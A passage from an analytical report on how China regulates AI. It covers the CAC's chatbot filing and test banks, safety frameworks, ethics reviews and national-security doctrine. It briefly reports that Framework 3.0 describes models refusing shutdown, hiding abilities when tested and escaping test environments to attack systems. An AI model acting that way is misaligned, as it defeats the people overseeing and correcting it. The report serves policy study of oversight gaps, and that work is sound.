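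Formally, the 2023 measures only extended the old registry to new products, but the CAC built a second, much stricter procedure alongside it. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, reconstructs this procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. The lawyers sometimes contradicted one another, partly because the CAC kept changing the process.

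### A chatbot's path to release

A start-up in Hangzhou that has trained its own chatbot would normally begin by talking informally to the provincial CAC office. According to Tech Jack Solutions' compliance guide, no regulation requires this step, but all companies take it. The start-up would then enter its algorithm in the old registry, which is largely a formality.

The full filing is harder. The start-up has to submit its own security assessment, its user agreement, the rules it gave the people who labelled its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also has to give the provincial office accounts to test the chatbot before launch. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC hires outside agencies for this testing. If the testers dislike the answers, the start-up adjusts the model and the testers try again, sometimes for several rounds. A company can't formally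 fail, but it can be stuck at this stage for a long time.

Bit Wise's sources disagreed about who does the main review. Some thought provincial offices tested models themselves, while others thought these offices only forwarded the documents to the central CAC in Beijing. The practice may vary by province. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the provincial office announces it and the central CAC adds it to a national list. The start-up then has to display the model's name and filing number in its product.

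A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model only has to register the app with the local office, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* explains. According to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, the company needs a full filing if it fine-tunes the model or runs its own copy.

The CAC had accepted 190 filings by August 2024, 796 by the end of February 2026 and 988 by the end of June. It accepted about as many in those last four months as in the first year of the system. The average filing in Beijing now takes two months, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The shorter wait helps start-ups but leaves little time to review each model.

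After launch, the company has to repeat its own safety assessment whenever it makes an important update, and the CAC stays in contact with it, much as it does with social media platforms. In 2026 the CAC penalised several apps, including the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI, for breaking the labelling rules (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*).

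Scholars have disagreed about whether this is a licensing system. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only have to register their assessments and don't need a licence. Sheehan argued that the CAC runs a licensing system in practice, because it withholds its acceptance until it considers a model safe. The evidence in Bit Wise supports Sheehan's view, at least for chatbots open to the public. Zhang's description is much more accurate for the old registry and the shorter route for apps.

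### The safety standard in numbers

Companies prepare for the CAC's tests with a national standard, SAMR and SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which the state market regulator and the standards administration issued in April 2025. It took effect on 1 November that year. It lists 31 risks in five categories:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to pornography;
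- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as privacy;
- two kinds of inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

The developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two categories, political content and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14 risks. These minimums add up to 850 questions for the first two categories and 280 for the other risks, and the developer chooses how to fill the rest of the bank. The developer must also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and update it every week.

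Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. The model should refuse the questions in the first bank and answer those in the second, which cover subjects such as Chinese history, ethnic groups and health. The second bank stops a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything sensitive.

In the invented example below, the Hangzhou start-up uses the smallest samples that the standard allows.

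| Test | Questions | Pass mark | First attempt | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90% | 940 (94%) | 925 (92.5%) |
| Acceptable answers, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 90% | 930 (93%) | 920 (92%) |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% | 294 (98%) | 287 (95.7%) |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | At most 5% | 24 (8%) | 12 (4%) |

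The standard requires the chatbot to pass every test, and it fails the first time because it is too cautious. After retraining, it gives slightly more unacceptable answers but passes. The provincial office may still send it back. When the standard was still a draft, NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, advised developers to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent, or 291 of the 300 questions. Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, cites this advice as evidence that provincial offices often demand more than the written minimum.

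The standard also covers training data. A developer must reject any source if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, at least 96 percent of a sample of 4,000 items must pass a manual check. Bit Wise notes that a company could hide non-compliant data from the CAC, and Chinese lawyers consider the rules on data sources hard to enforce.

### What the test leaves out

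The list of 31 risks does not mention cyber attacks, biological weapons or loss of control. An earlier technical document from February 2024 directed developers to pay attention to models that could deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make weapons. The draft standard omitted that passage three months later, and so does the final list. A question about malware could perhaps come under the catch-all for content that other laws prohibit, but developers do not have to include such a question.

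The scoring suits offensive content better than dangerous abilities. A chatbot can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, and a mildly sexist joke counts as much as a call for violence. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but it would be unacceptable for instructions on growing a virus.

The question banks also don't measure how well a model resists a determined attacker. Developers have to monitor for attacks once the service is running, but assessors check this by reading the developer's documents and logs. AISI's testers spend hours looking for a jailbreak, which these assessors don't have to do. Developers can run all the tests themselves or use an outside agency, and almost none used one in 2024.

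The CAC may test for more than this, but it has not published what its own testers ask. In interviews more than two years ago, everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected political content to come first.

### From political content to loss of control

The CAC has set out its wider concerns in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which its specialists have revised every September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration and Framework 2.0, dated 15 September 2025, to an instruction manual. CNCERT, the national team that coordinates responses to cyber attacks, organised the drafting of Framework 2.0 under the CAC's guidance.

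Framework 2.0 groups risks by whether they come from the technology itself, its use or its wider effects on society. It covers the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that AI escapes human control. It also recommends more than 30 safety measures for different stages of a system's life. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and operators should keep logs.

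Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, interpret it as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, went further in a commentary on the CAC's website, arguing that the main aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, according to China Daily.

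The newest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is more concrete and describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems. It warns that an agent with a legitimate task could decide by itself to launch a cyber attack. That closely resembles what happened in AISI's tests in July.

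TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, is responsible for turning such concerns into technical requirements. Its chairman, Wang Jingtao, is also a deputy director of the CAC, according to SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards. In March 2026, the committee's new AI working group, WG9, invited organisations to join. In May, more than 350 people from over 200 organisations met in Shanghai to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). In November, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) described plans for a broad set of standards that would also cover development, but gave no timetable.

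So far, the rules that bind companies have changed much less than the frameworks:

| Document | Main subject | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm and deep synthesis rules, 2022 | Recommendations and synthetic content | Yes |
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Services for the public | Yes |
| Basic safety standard, 2025 | The 31 content risks | Not legally, but companies need it for a filing |
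| Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 | All AI risks, including loss of control | No |
| WG9's proposed standards | AI safety and security | Not yet |

A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #23*. The CAC and the planning and industry ministries (the NDRC and MIIT) have jointly issued guidelines on AI agents.

The line between binding and voluntary standards is less firm than the table suggests. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, expects regulators to use Framework 3.0 as a benchmark although it is not mandatory. The basic safety standard became compulsory in practice because companies had to submit documents based on it. The CAC could make a WG9 standard on cyber misuse compulsory in the same way, without a new law.

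### Models that never reach the CAC

The duty to file applies to services for the public, so it does not cover a company that uses a model only for its own staff or a university that trains one for research. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models, and developers had filed about 45 percent of them. Research institutions had developed 60 of the models and may never have planned to put them online. Bit Wise heard that the CAC sometimes required a filing for products meant only for businesses, so it is not entirely clear which services must file.

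This is a serious gap for loss of control, because a developer could run its strongest agents on internal work for months, and one could escape, before the developer had to file anything. Framework 3.0 describes such an escape but does not require companies to report one to the CAC. The EU's AI Office has a similar problem with unreleased models, although it can argue that the AI Act covers their development.

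The standard defines a provider as somebody who offers a service through an interactive interface, a programming interface or similar means, a definition that fits the open release of model weights poorly. The developer must file for its own public chatbot, and so must any Chinese company that runs the downloaded model as a public service. But somebody who runs the model privately doesn't need to file, and the CAC has no control over a user in Brazil.

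By the end of 2025, Chinese developers had released more than 1,500 large models, and 748 services had completed a filing, according to a report described by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026). The difference suggests that the CAC's tests miss many models. It does not show that companies broke the rules, because one model can support several services and many models support none.

Chinese developers defend open release partly by arguing that security teams can inspect the models and adapt them for defence, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes. But Framework 3.0 acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also lists prohibited conduct in downloading and using such models, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), though these prohibitions have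 no legal force of their own.

### Can a censor handle frontier risk?

The CAC already has much of what Byrne's committee wants for Britain. It sees public chatbots before release and can hold them back. Bit Wise suggested in 2024 that a licensing system designed for political control could later become a powerful tool against frontier risks. Sheehan considers the CAC and its subordinate bodies the best Chinese partners for talks on mandatory testing, and expects WG9 to become important in how China deals with frontier AI. CNCERT also gives the CAC expertise in cyber attacks that an ordinary censor would lack.

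The case against rests mostly on the CAC's record. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* finds that the government's top priority is controlling information, and that companies have lighter upfront duties for other risks. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a standards body's guidelines on AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly. Geopolitechs describes a regulator that has not rushed to issue new binding rules and has used the frameworks to keep its influence.

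The skills needed are also different. An official can judge a political answer by reading it, but only a virologist, perhaps with a laboratory, can tell whether instructions for making a pathogen would work. Testing an autonomous agent requires simulated networks and a lot of computing power. The CAC could borrow experts from Chinese universities and laboratories, many of which helped to write the basic safety standard. It would also have to concentrate on the few most capable models. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was considering a similar change, reviewing only high-risk models thoroughly, because it was struggling with the number of filings.

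Officials' incentives may be harder to change than their skills. An official who approves a chatbot that insults the leadership will probably be in trouble within days, but one who never asks about biological misuse may face no consequences unless there is an attack.

The evidence so far suggests that the CAC manages political content risk capably, and that it could take responsibility for frontier risk but has not yet done so. It could address cyber misuse through public chatbots fairly quickly by adding harder tests to the filing process.

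Outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had. The CAC publishes the filings it accepts, but not the ones it delays. Companies also disclose little. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), an article on Chinese developers, reports that only nine of 857 model releases had a public risk assessment before launch. If somebody used a CAC-approved model to attack a hospital, Cai Qi could demand to know what the testers had checked, but the hospital's patients could not.

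## How China's planning, industry and science bodies share the remaining work

The CAC decides which chatbots reach the Chinese public, but other bodies plan the country's data centres, fund its research and bring AI into its factories. The most important are the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy; the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees manufacturing; and the science ministry (MOST), which works on research strategy. They also deal with some risks that the CAC's tests don't cover, such as those that arise during a model's development.

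### What each body controls

The NDRC has considerable power over public funding. Its early work on AI was mostly building computing infrastructure. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the gap with the United States alarmed China's leaders, who had just spent two years cracking down on technology companies. According to Sheehan, this alarm was apparently why they gave the NDRC its unannounced job of coordinating AI policy.

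Sheehan has heard that a vice-chair of the NDRC leads a cross-government working group on AI, but could not confirm it and does not know how well the coordination works. There are some public signs that the NDRC has become more important: its name has come second on key AI regulations since mid-2023, and it leads the work on AI+, the State Council's plan to spread AI through the economy. Leading AI+ gives it a conflict of interest as a coordinator, because it has to get AI into use quickly and may be reluctant to let another ministry slow that down.

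MIIT is responsible for AI in industry. In December 2025, it drew up a plan for AI in manufacturing with seven other bodies, including the CAC and the NDRC (translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, 2026). MIIT also co-signs the CAC's AI rules and does much of the technical work behind them. It relies on subordinate institutes such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which tests and certifies products and helps set standards. However, the CAC controls the filing that a public chatbot needs.

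MOST used to be the leading ministry for AI. It probably wrote the national AI plan of 2017, and in 2021 it published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control. In 2023 the Communist Party revived its Central Science and Technology Commission, and made MOST the commission's office, much as the CAC is the office of the cyberspace commission. Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's most senior leaders, chairs the science commission. MOST gave up secondary duties such as agricultural research to concentrate on scientific strategy, but it still funds major national projects.

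People in China told Sheehan that MOST is now supposed to resemble the White House's science office. It can tell the leadership where AI is heading, including whether humans might lose control of it, but it has only an indirect role in regulating companies.

### The ethics review rules

The rules on AI ethics reviews show how the three bodies and the CAC divide their work. MOST led the early push for compulsory ethics reviews in sensitive sciences, and general rules followed in 2023. MIIT took over when the government wrote separate rules for AI. It published a draft in August 2025, and ten bodies issued the final version in spring 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* gives an English translation.

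The rules apply to AI research and development in China that may raise ethical risks, for example to health, public order or human dignity. Suppose a company in Chengdu wants to develop an AI system that can shut down parts of a chemical plant by itself:

1. The project leader applies to the company's own ethics committee with a technical plan, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. A company without a suitable committee can use an outside service centre.
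2. At least five committee members meet, including experts in AI, ethics and law. They check, among other things, whether users can control and override the system. They have 30 days to approve the project, reject it or ask for changes.
3. The project also needs a second review, because highly autonomous systems for safety-critical settings are on a special list. The provincial authority convenes a panel of experts, which has another 30 days.
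4. The committee makes the final decision in light of the panel's opinion. It then reviews the project again, normally at least every six months, and can suspend or stop it.

The other two entries on the special list are systems that combine humans and machines in ways that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health, and systems that can influence public opinion. MIIT and MOST can jointly change the list.

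These rules cover the development stage, which the CAC's filing system largely misses. A company that tests a powerful agent only on its own computers may still need an ethics review. But unless the project is on the list, the only reviewer may be a committee the company set up. A coding agent that could break out of a test environment does not obviously belong on the list, because software development is not usually safety-critical.

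The final version also requires less of developers. The draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), required them to assess risks from a technology's "intended use, misuse, and abuse", whereas the final version mentions only the technology's expected application. A committee can still ask how criminals might use a model, but a developer could argue that its submission need not cover this.

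Article 26 leaves another gap, because a product on the special list may not need expert panel review if it already goes through a registration or filing process that checks ethics. This spares companies a second official review of the same product. Public chatbots belong on the list because they can influence opinion, but a very capable one could skip the panel because of its CAC filing, even though the CAC's standard leaves out loss of control. The company's own committee would then be the only reviewer with a clear reason to ask whether people could control the model.

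It is too early to know how strict the reviews will be. In May 2026 MIIT started a pilot programme in provinces that have national zones for AI innovation, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

### What the joint signatures record

Chinese ministries rarely argue in public, so the text they sign is often the best evidence of what they agreed. The ethics rules read like a settlement:

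| Article | What it provides | Who gains or keeps influence |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | MIIT and MOST draw up the special list with other departments | Both ministries |
| 26 | The expert panel may be unnecessary where filing rules already cover ethics | The CAC |
| 29 | MOST coordinates the supervision of science ethics in general; MIIT leads on AI | MOST keeps the wider field, MIIT gets AI |
| 30 | MOST and the other departments share registration data | All of them |
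| 36 | MIIT interprets the rules together with other departments | Mainly MIIT |

The signatures also help the rules reach local officials. MIIT has no authority over the health commission's provincial offices, which answer to the commission. The notice that introduced the rules therefore went to the local branches of the bodies that signed it, as the text in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* shows. A hospital that develops a diagnostic tool can get its instructions from health officials it already deals with.

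The culture ministry and the financial regulator dropped off the list of signatories between the draft and the final version, and the education ministry joined it. Adding the education ministry makes sense because universities have to set up ethics committees too. The reasons for the departures are unknown. The financial regulator may have objected to the rules or preferred to write its own, which Article 35 allows.

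The CAC fell from second place in the draft's list of names to eighth in the final version, probably as a matter of protocol rather than a defeat. The draft listed it under its Party name, as the office of the cyberspace commission, and the final version used its state name. Both versions also contain the Article 26 exemption that protects the CAC's filing system, which makes a defeat less likely.

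### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The ethics rules specify who supervises the reviews, but they do not create a national body to test frontier models. China had an opportunity to set one up in 2024. The United States was preparing to host the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes that November, and foreign contacts told China it would need its own institute to be considered for an invitation. Chinese scientists worried about AI pressed the government to found one.

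Several groups wanted the role of China's AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes new institutions in Beijing and Shanghai and websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024 and later led a separate institute for the city of Beijing. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy were also competing to control the new body.

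None of them won outright. In February 2025, three months after the American meeting, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared at the AI summit in Paris. It is a network of existing organisations:

- Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, under the policy scholar Xue Lan;
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence;
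- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory;
- CAICT, MIIT's testing and standards institute;
- CCID, another MIIT research centre, which had done little on AI internationally and may be there to speak for industry.

In Chinese, the association is called a research network, and "development" comes before "safety" in its name. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its best-known supporter, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, warned a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI more powerful than themselves.

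The association mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Unlike Britain's AISI, it does not test models itself. Some of its members do, for risks ranging from content that could harm China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. France's INESIA also brings existing organisations together, but its place in the French state is much clearer.

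It is unclear who is responsible for the association. Singer and colleagues find its claim to government support credible but could not establish its exact relationship with the government. Sheehan's contacts said it comes under the NDRC, although it is not formally part of the government. Setting it up as a network let the leadership avoid choosing between rival institutions and gave Chinese experts a recognised way to meet foreign counterparts. But there is no sign that the association could make a developer respond if the Shanghai laboratory found that the developer's new model could help someone make a pathogen.

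### Does China lack an evaluator of frontier risk?

Asia Society's 2026 paper *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that Beijing has no "clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". The people with the specialist skills to test models are not the people with the authority to act on the results. The paper finds much the same problem in Washington.

The evidence for this is good, although some of it comes from private conversations:

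| Body | What public documents show | What outside analysts report or infer |
|---|---|---|
| NDRC | It leads the AI+ plan and co-signs AI rules | It coordinates AI policy and oversees CnAISDA |
| MIIT | It leads on AI ethics reviews and industrial AI | It does much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules |
| MOST | It coordinates science ethics and is the office of a Party commission | It advises the leadership on where AI is heading |
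| CnAISDA | It presents itself as China's version of an AI safety institute | It has government support but no clear powers of its own |

None of these bodies has a published duty to decide whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release. The CAC comes closest, and the police and the Ministry of State Security have expertise in cyber attacks. The Asia Society's claim is therefore somewhat too strong for cyber misuse through public chatbots, which the CAC could add to its existing tests. The claim is much more convincing for biological weapons and for agents that a company uses only internally. The Asia Society also notes that China's technical institutes do not appear to have the close links with biosecurity experts and the police that classified testing would need.

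An unclear division of labour may matter less in China, because the Party can settle a dispute between ministries whenever its leaders care enough. Events in 2023 give this some support. The leadership created a National Data Administration under the NDRC to get more economic use out of data, which took some power from the CAC. The new body's first director came from the CAC, perhaps as a compromise. In the same year the Party turned MOST into a commission's office. A British prime minister can reorganise departments just as quickly, but China's leaders can also order companies to cooperate without waiting for a new law.

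These bodies answer to several leaders below Xi Jinping. Cai Qi oversees the CAC, Ding Xuexiang oversees MOST and formally the NDRC, and Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees MIIT. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who used to head the NDRC, still has influence there because his protégé runs it. Asia Society thinks Xi has deliberately balanced these portfolios instead of putting one person in charge of all of AI. If the CAC and MOST disagreed about who should examine a self-copying model, the dispute would be between Cai and Ding, who both sit on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body, and Xi would probably have to settle it.

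The contest over the safety institute tests the counter-argument. Rival groups wanted the job, the matter had international importance, and China's leaders could have settled the dispute, but the result was a network with no clear powers rather than an evaluator. The leaders may not have cared enough to choose, or they may have wanted to keep their options open. Even a firm decision from Xi would only give an institute authority. It would still need biologists, secure laboratories and access to unreleased models, which take longer to arrange.

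### Who speaks for China in talks with the United States

Talks with Washington have forced China's leadership to choose who represents the other bodies. The first official US-China dialogue on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired it, according to Geopolitechs. MOST, the NDRC, the CAC and MIIT all sent representatives. The meeting produced no agreement, which Asia Society blames partly on the choice of general diplomats to run the talks. It points out that the foreign ministry lacks the rank and budget to direct the bodies that manage AI at home.

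After Xi and Donald Trump met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new dialogue, this time through economic officials. He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation at trade talks in New York on 20 September, where the two sides also discussed AI, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

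Later that week Xi and Trump agreed on a continuing dialogue, with another round in November, and on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), which announced the agreement, did not name anyone to lead China's side. He Lifeng is the obvious candidate, and Sheehan had already identified him as Bessent's most logical counterpart. As a vice-premier, he has far more influence with the ministries than Yang Tao had. But his main responsibilities are finance and trade, and the CAC, which has the most experience of compulsory testing, is in Cai Qi's part of the system. If the Americans wanted to compare methods for testing models, He Lifeng would need Cai's officials to take part.

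EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments had not announced a separate date for the next round of talks, and that their public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what kind of incident it was for. An American official with an urgent warning about a runaway agent might reach the foreign ministry, the NDRC or the CAC, and whichever body received it would have to work out which of the others should act.

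## AI safety in China's national security policy since 2024

China's AI regulators and planners work under a doctrine that treats almost every field as part of national security. Since July 2024, the Communist Party's most authoritative documents have counted AI safety among those fields. This has made AI safety more politically important, but the Party has not publicly put any particular body in charge of it.

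### Xi Jinping's view of national security

In 2014, Xi introduced the comprehensive national security concept, which official English texts call the "holistic approach". Most governments use "national security" mainly for armies, spies and borders, but Xi's concept also covers the economy, culture, the environment and cyberspace. The Diplomat (2025) lists AI, biosecurity and public health among the newer threats it covers. The Party's top leaders can take over national security matters, whereas the EU's AI Office has to leave them to the member states.

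The concept ranks its aims. According to China Daily, the people's security is the "ultimate goal", political security is the "fundamental task" and national interests are the "guiding principle". Political security means keeping the Party in absolute control and preserving the socialist system. Officials therefore have a fairly clear instruction to put political stability first when it conflicts with another kind of security.

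Also in 2014, the Party set up the Central National Security Commission to centralise security decisions, according to the think tank Beyond the Horizon. Xi chairs it. Cai Qi, who oversees the CAC through the cyberspace commission, also holds a position in the security commission, so Asia Society expects the CAC's warnings about AI to reach top leaders quickly. But the security commission publishes little about its work, and there is no public sign that it has taken on frontier risk itself.

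The Chinese word *anquan* makes all these documents harder to interpret because it means both safety and security. English speakers usually associate safety with accidents and security with enemies. In 2018 DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, used "secure, reliable, and controllable" for one of the leadership's phrases about AI. When Xi used the phrase again in 2025, another American translator wrote "safety" instead. Both translations are correct. An official who promises AI *anquan* could mean that agents will stay inside their test environments, that chatbots will never embarrass the Party, or both.

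### The Third Plenum decision of July 2024

The Central Committee, a few hundred of the Party's senior officials, holds full meetings once or twice a year to set the country's direction. The third meeting after a party congress usually deals with economic reform. At the one in July 2024, the committee adopted a long decision on subjects from taxation to childcare, to be carried out by 2029.

The China Studies Centre's *Third Plenum of the 20th Central Committee* (2024) reprints the official English text, in which the Party promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". This promise is in chapter XIII, on national security, at the end of item 51, which also covers disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, biosafety and cybersecurity. The Party also wants to "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing" generative AI, but this appears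 in chapter X, on culture, in an item about online content, public opinion and the protection of children on the internet.

The difference in verbs is probably deliberate. The Party says "improve" for the management of generative AI because the CAC already registers and tests chatbots, and "institute" for the oversight of AI safety because the drafters thought no such system existed yet. If the leaders had thought the CAC's filing system was enough, they could have covered both subjects in the chapter on culture.

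The rest of item 51 suggests they may have had in mind a regulator like those for food, medicines and factories, which inspect companies and investigate accidents. The decision calls for investigations of workplace accidents "to determine liability" and refers to a "responsibility system" for food and drugs. A similar AI regulator would examine dangerous models before release and find out who was at fault when one caused harm.

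But the decision does not name such a regulator. It does not name one for food either, but China already has a food regulator, so responsibility there is clear. For AI, the placement fits several candidates. Cybersecurity comes immediately before AI in the same sentence, and both the CAC and the police work on cybersecurity. The emergency authorities could also claim AI, because the Party lists it with disasters. The placement is therefore good evidence that the leaders wanted more than control of online content, but only weak evidence of whom they wanted to put in charge.

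The Party's official study materials, whose editors included Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, support this interpretation. According to *AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024), the materials emphasise "forward looking prevention" and group AI safety with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. They also mention the EU's AI legislation and the international AI safety summits favourably. Ng works at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing.

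The decision also leaves open whether oversight needs a new law. NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024) counts seven laws that the Party named for adoption or revision, including a finance law and an environmental code. None is about AI, though the legislature can still pass laws that are not on the list.

In *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, the Chinese scholars Zhang and Li (2025) proposed a regulatory system led by government, with help from markets and community groups. They also presented it as a way to promote economic growth. Their proposal relies on cooperation between many participants, so it does not settle who would have the final say.

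### What the leadership has said since

The Politburo, the Party's two dozen most senior officials, held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025, its first since 2018. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reports that Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges". He asked for faster work on laws and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. Most of the speech covered other subjects, such as advanced chips, software, data and talent. Xi wanted China to control its own AI hardware and software. Xinhua's account does not say who should build the warning system.

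Specialists disagreed about how much had changed. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called Xi's words the most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date and expected regulation soon. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how closely they followed earlier statements. Xi had not mentioned large language models or agents, and the invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an older-style researcher known for computer vision. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted the stronger language but pointed out that Xi had described no specific danger. So far, China's laws have been more in line with Toner's caution, although Xi's later statements have fit Singer's view better.

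In May 2025 the Chinese government published a white paper on national security, which Trivium China covered under the title *New white paper makes AI central to natsec* (2025). However, there is no sign that the white paper gave any official body a specific duty on AI. The government also wrote in it that China "relies on its own strength to address security challenges" (Chinese government, 2025).

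China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. Officials said the change would strengthen monitoring and regulation of AI's security risks, according to China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025). But *AI Safety in China #23* noted that the new clause on AI gave regulators no new requirements to enforce.

A white paper on arms control followed in November 2025 and was more specific about one danger, the combination of AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, it appears to be the first document directly from the central government to highlight this danger. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber threats did not mention AI. Concordia AI suggests that the government may have raised the chemical danger simply to advertise China's part in an international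 workshop on AI and chemical safety.

The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 followed in March 2026 and mentions AI 30 times. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) finds that the new plan contains much more on safety than the previous one. The government wants to manage risks throughout an AI system's life and repeats Xi's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It also wants to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessments, which indirectly confirms the CAC's existing work. But the plan's only examples of risks are "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches", and testing for those would not show whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

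The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) came closer to claiming responsibility for the wider task when it called for faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks in its annual report, published at the same time. The NDRC already coordinates AI policy, so it could plausibly lead that work, but the report does not give it a legal duty to do so.

Xi went further in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech calls the remark Xi's first known mention of loss of control over AI in particular. He had raised a similar concern in January, at a Politburo session about future technologies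 in general.

| Date | Document or speech | What it asks for | Does it give a named body the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | New oversight systems for AI safety | No |
| April 2025 | Xi's speech to the Politburo | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | No |
| May 2025 | National security white paper | A broad approach to security that includes AI | No sign of it |
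| October 2025 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | Stronger monitoring and regulation | No new duties to enforce |
| March 2026 | Five-year plan | Risk management throughout an AI system's life | Not for frontier risk, as far as is known |
| March 2026 | NDRC annual report | A framework to prevent and control AI safety risks | Not clearly, though the NDRC may lead |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | Measures against loss of control | No sign of it |

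Some of this vagueness is normal. Concordia AI considers it sensible for a five-year plan to describe general mechanisms, because a list of specific AI risks would soon be out of date. Chinese leaders often set a direction and let ministries work out the details, as the CAC's specialists did in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. But several ministries can claim the same instruction, and none has to accept the blame if nobody carries it out.

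A comprehensive AI law could settle which government bodies are responsible for AI security. The government announced plans for one in June 2023, and by 2024 two groups of scholars had written drafts. Both included special requirements for AI systems above a certain size, similar to the EU's computing threshold. In March 2026, however, the legislature's leaders promised only more "legislative research". Concordia AI expects them to keep adding AI clauses to existing laws instead. In October its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, was still covering drafts by experts. It also covered China's new export controls on AI. The commerce ministry normally handles export controls, so it too may now have a part in AI security.

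### The two security ministries

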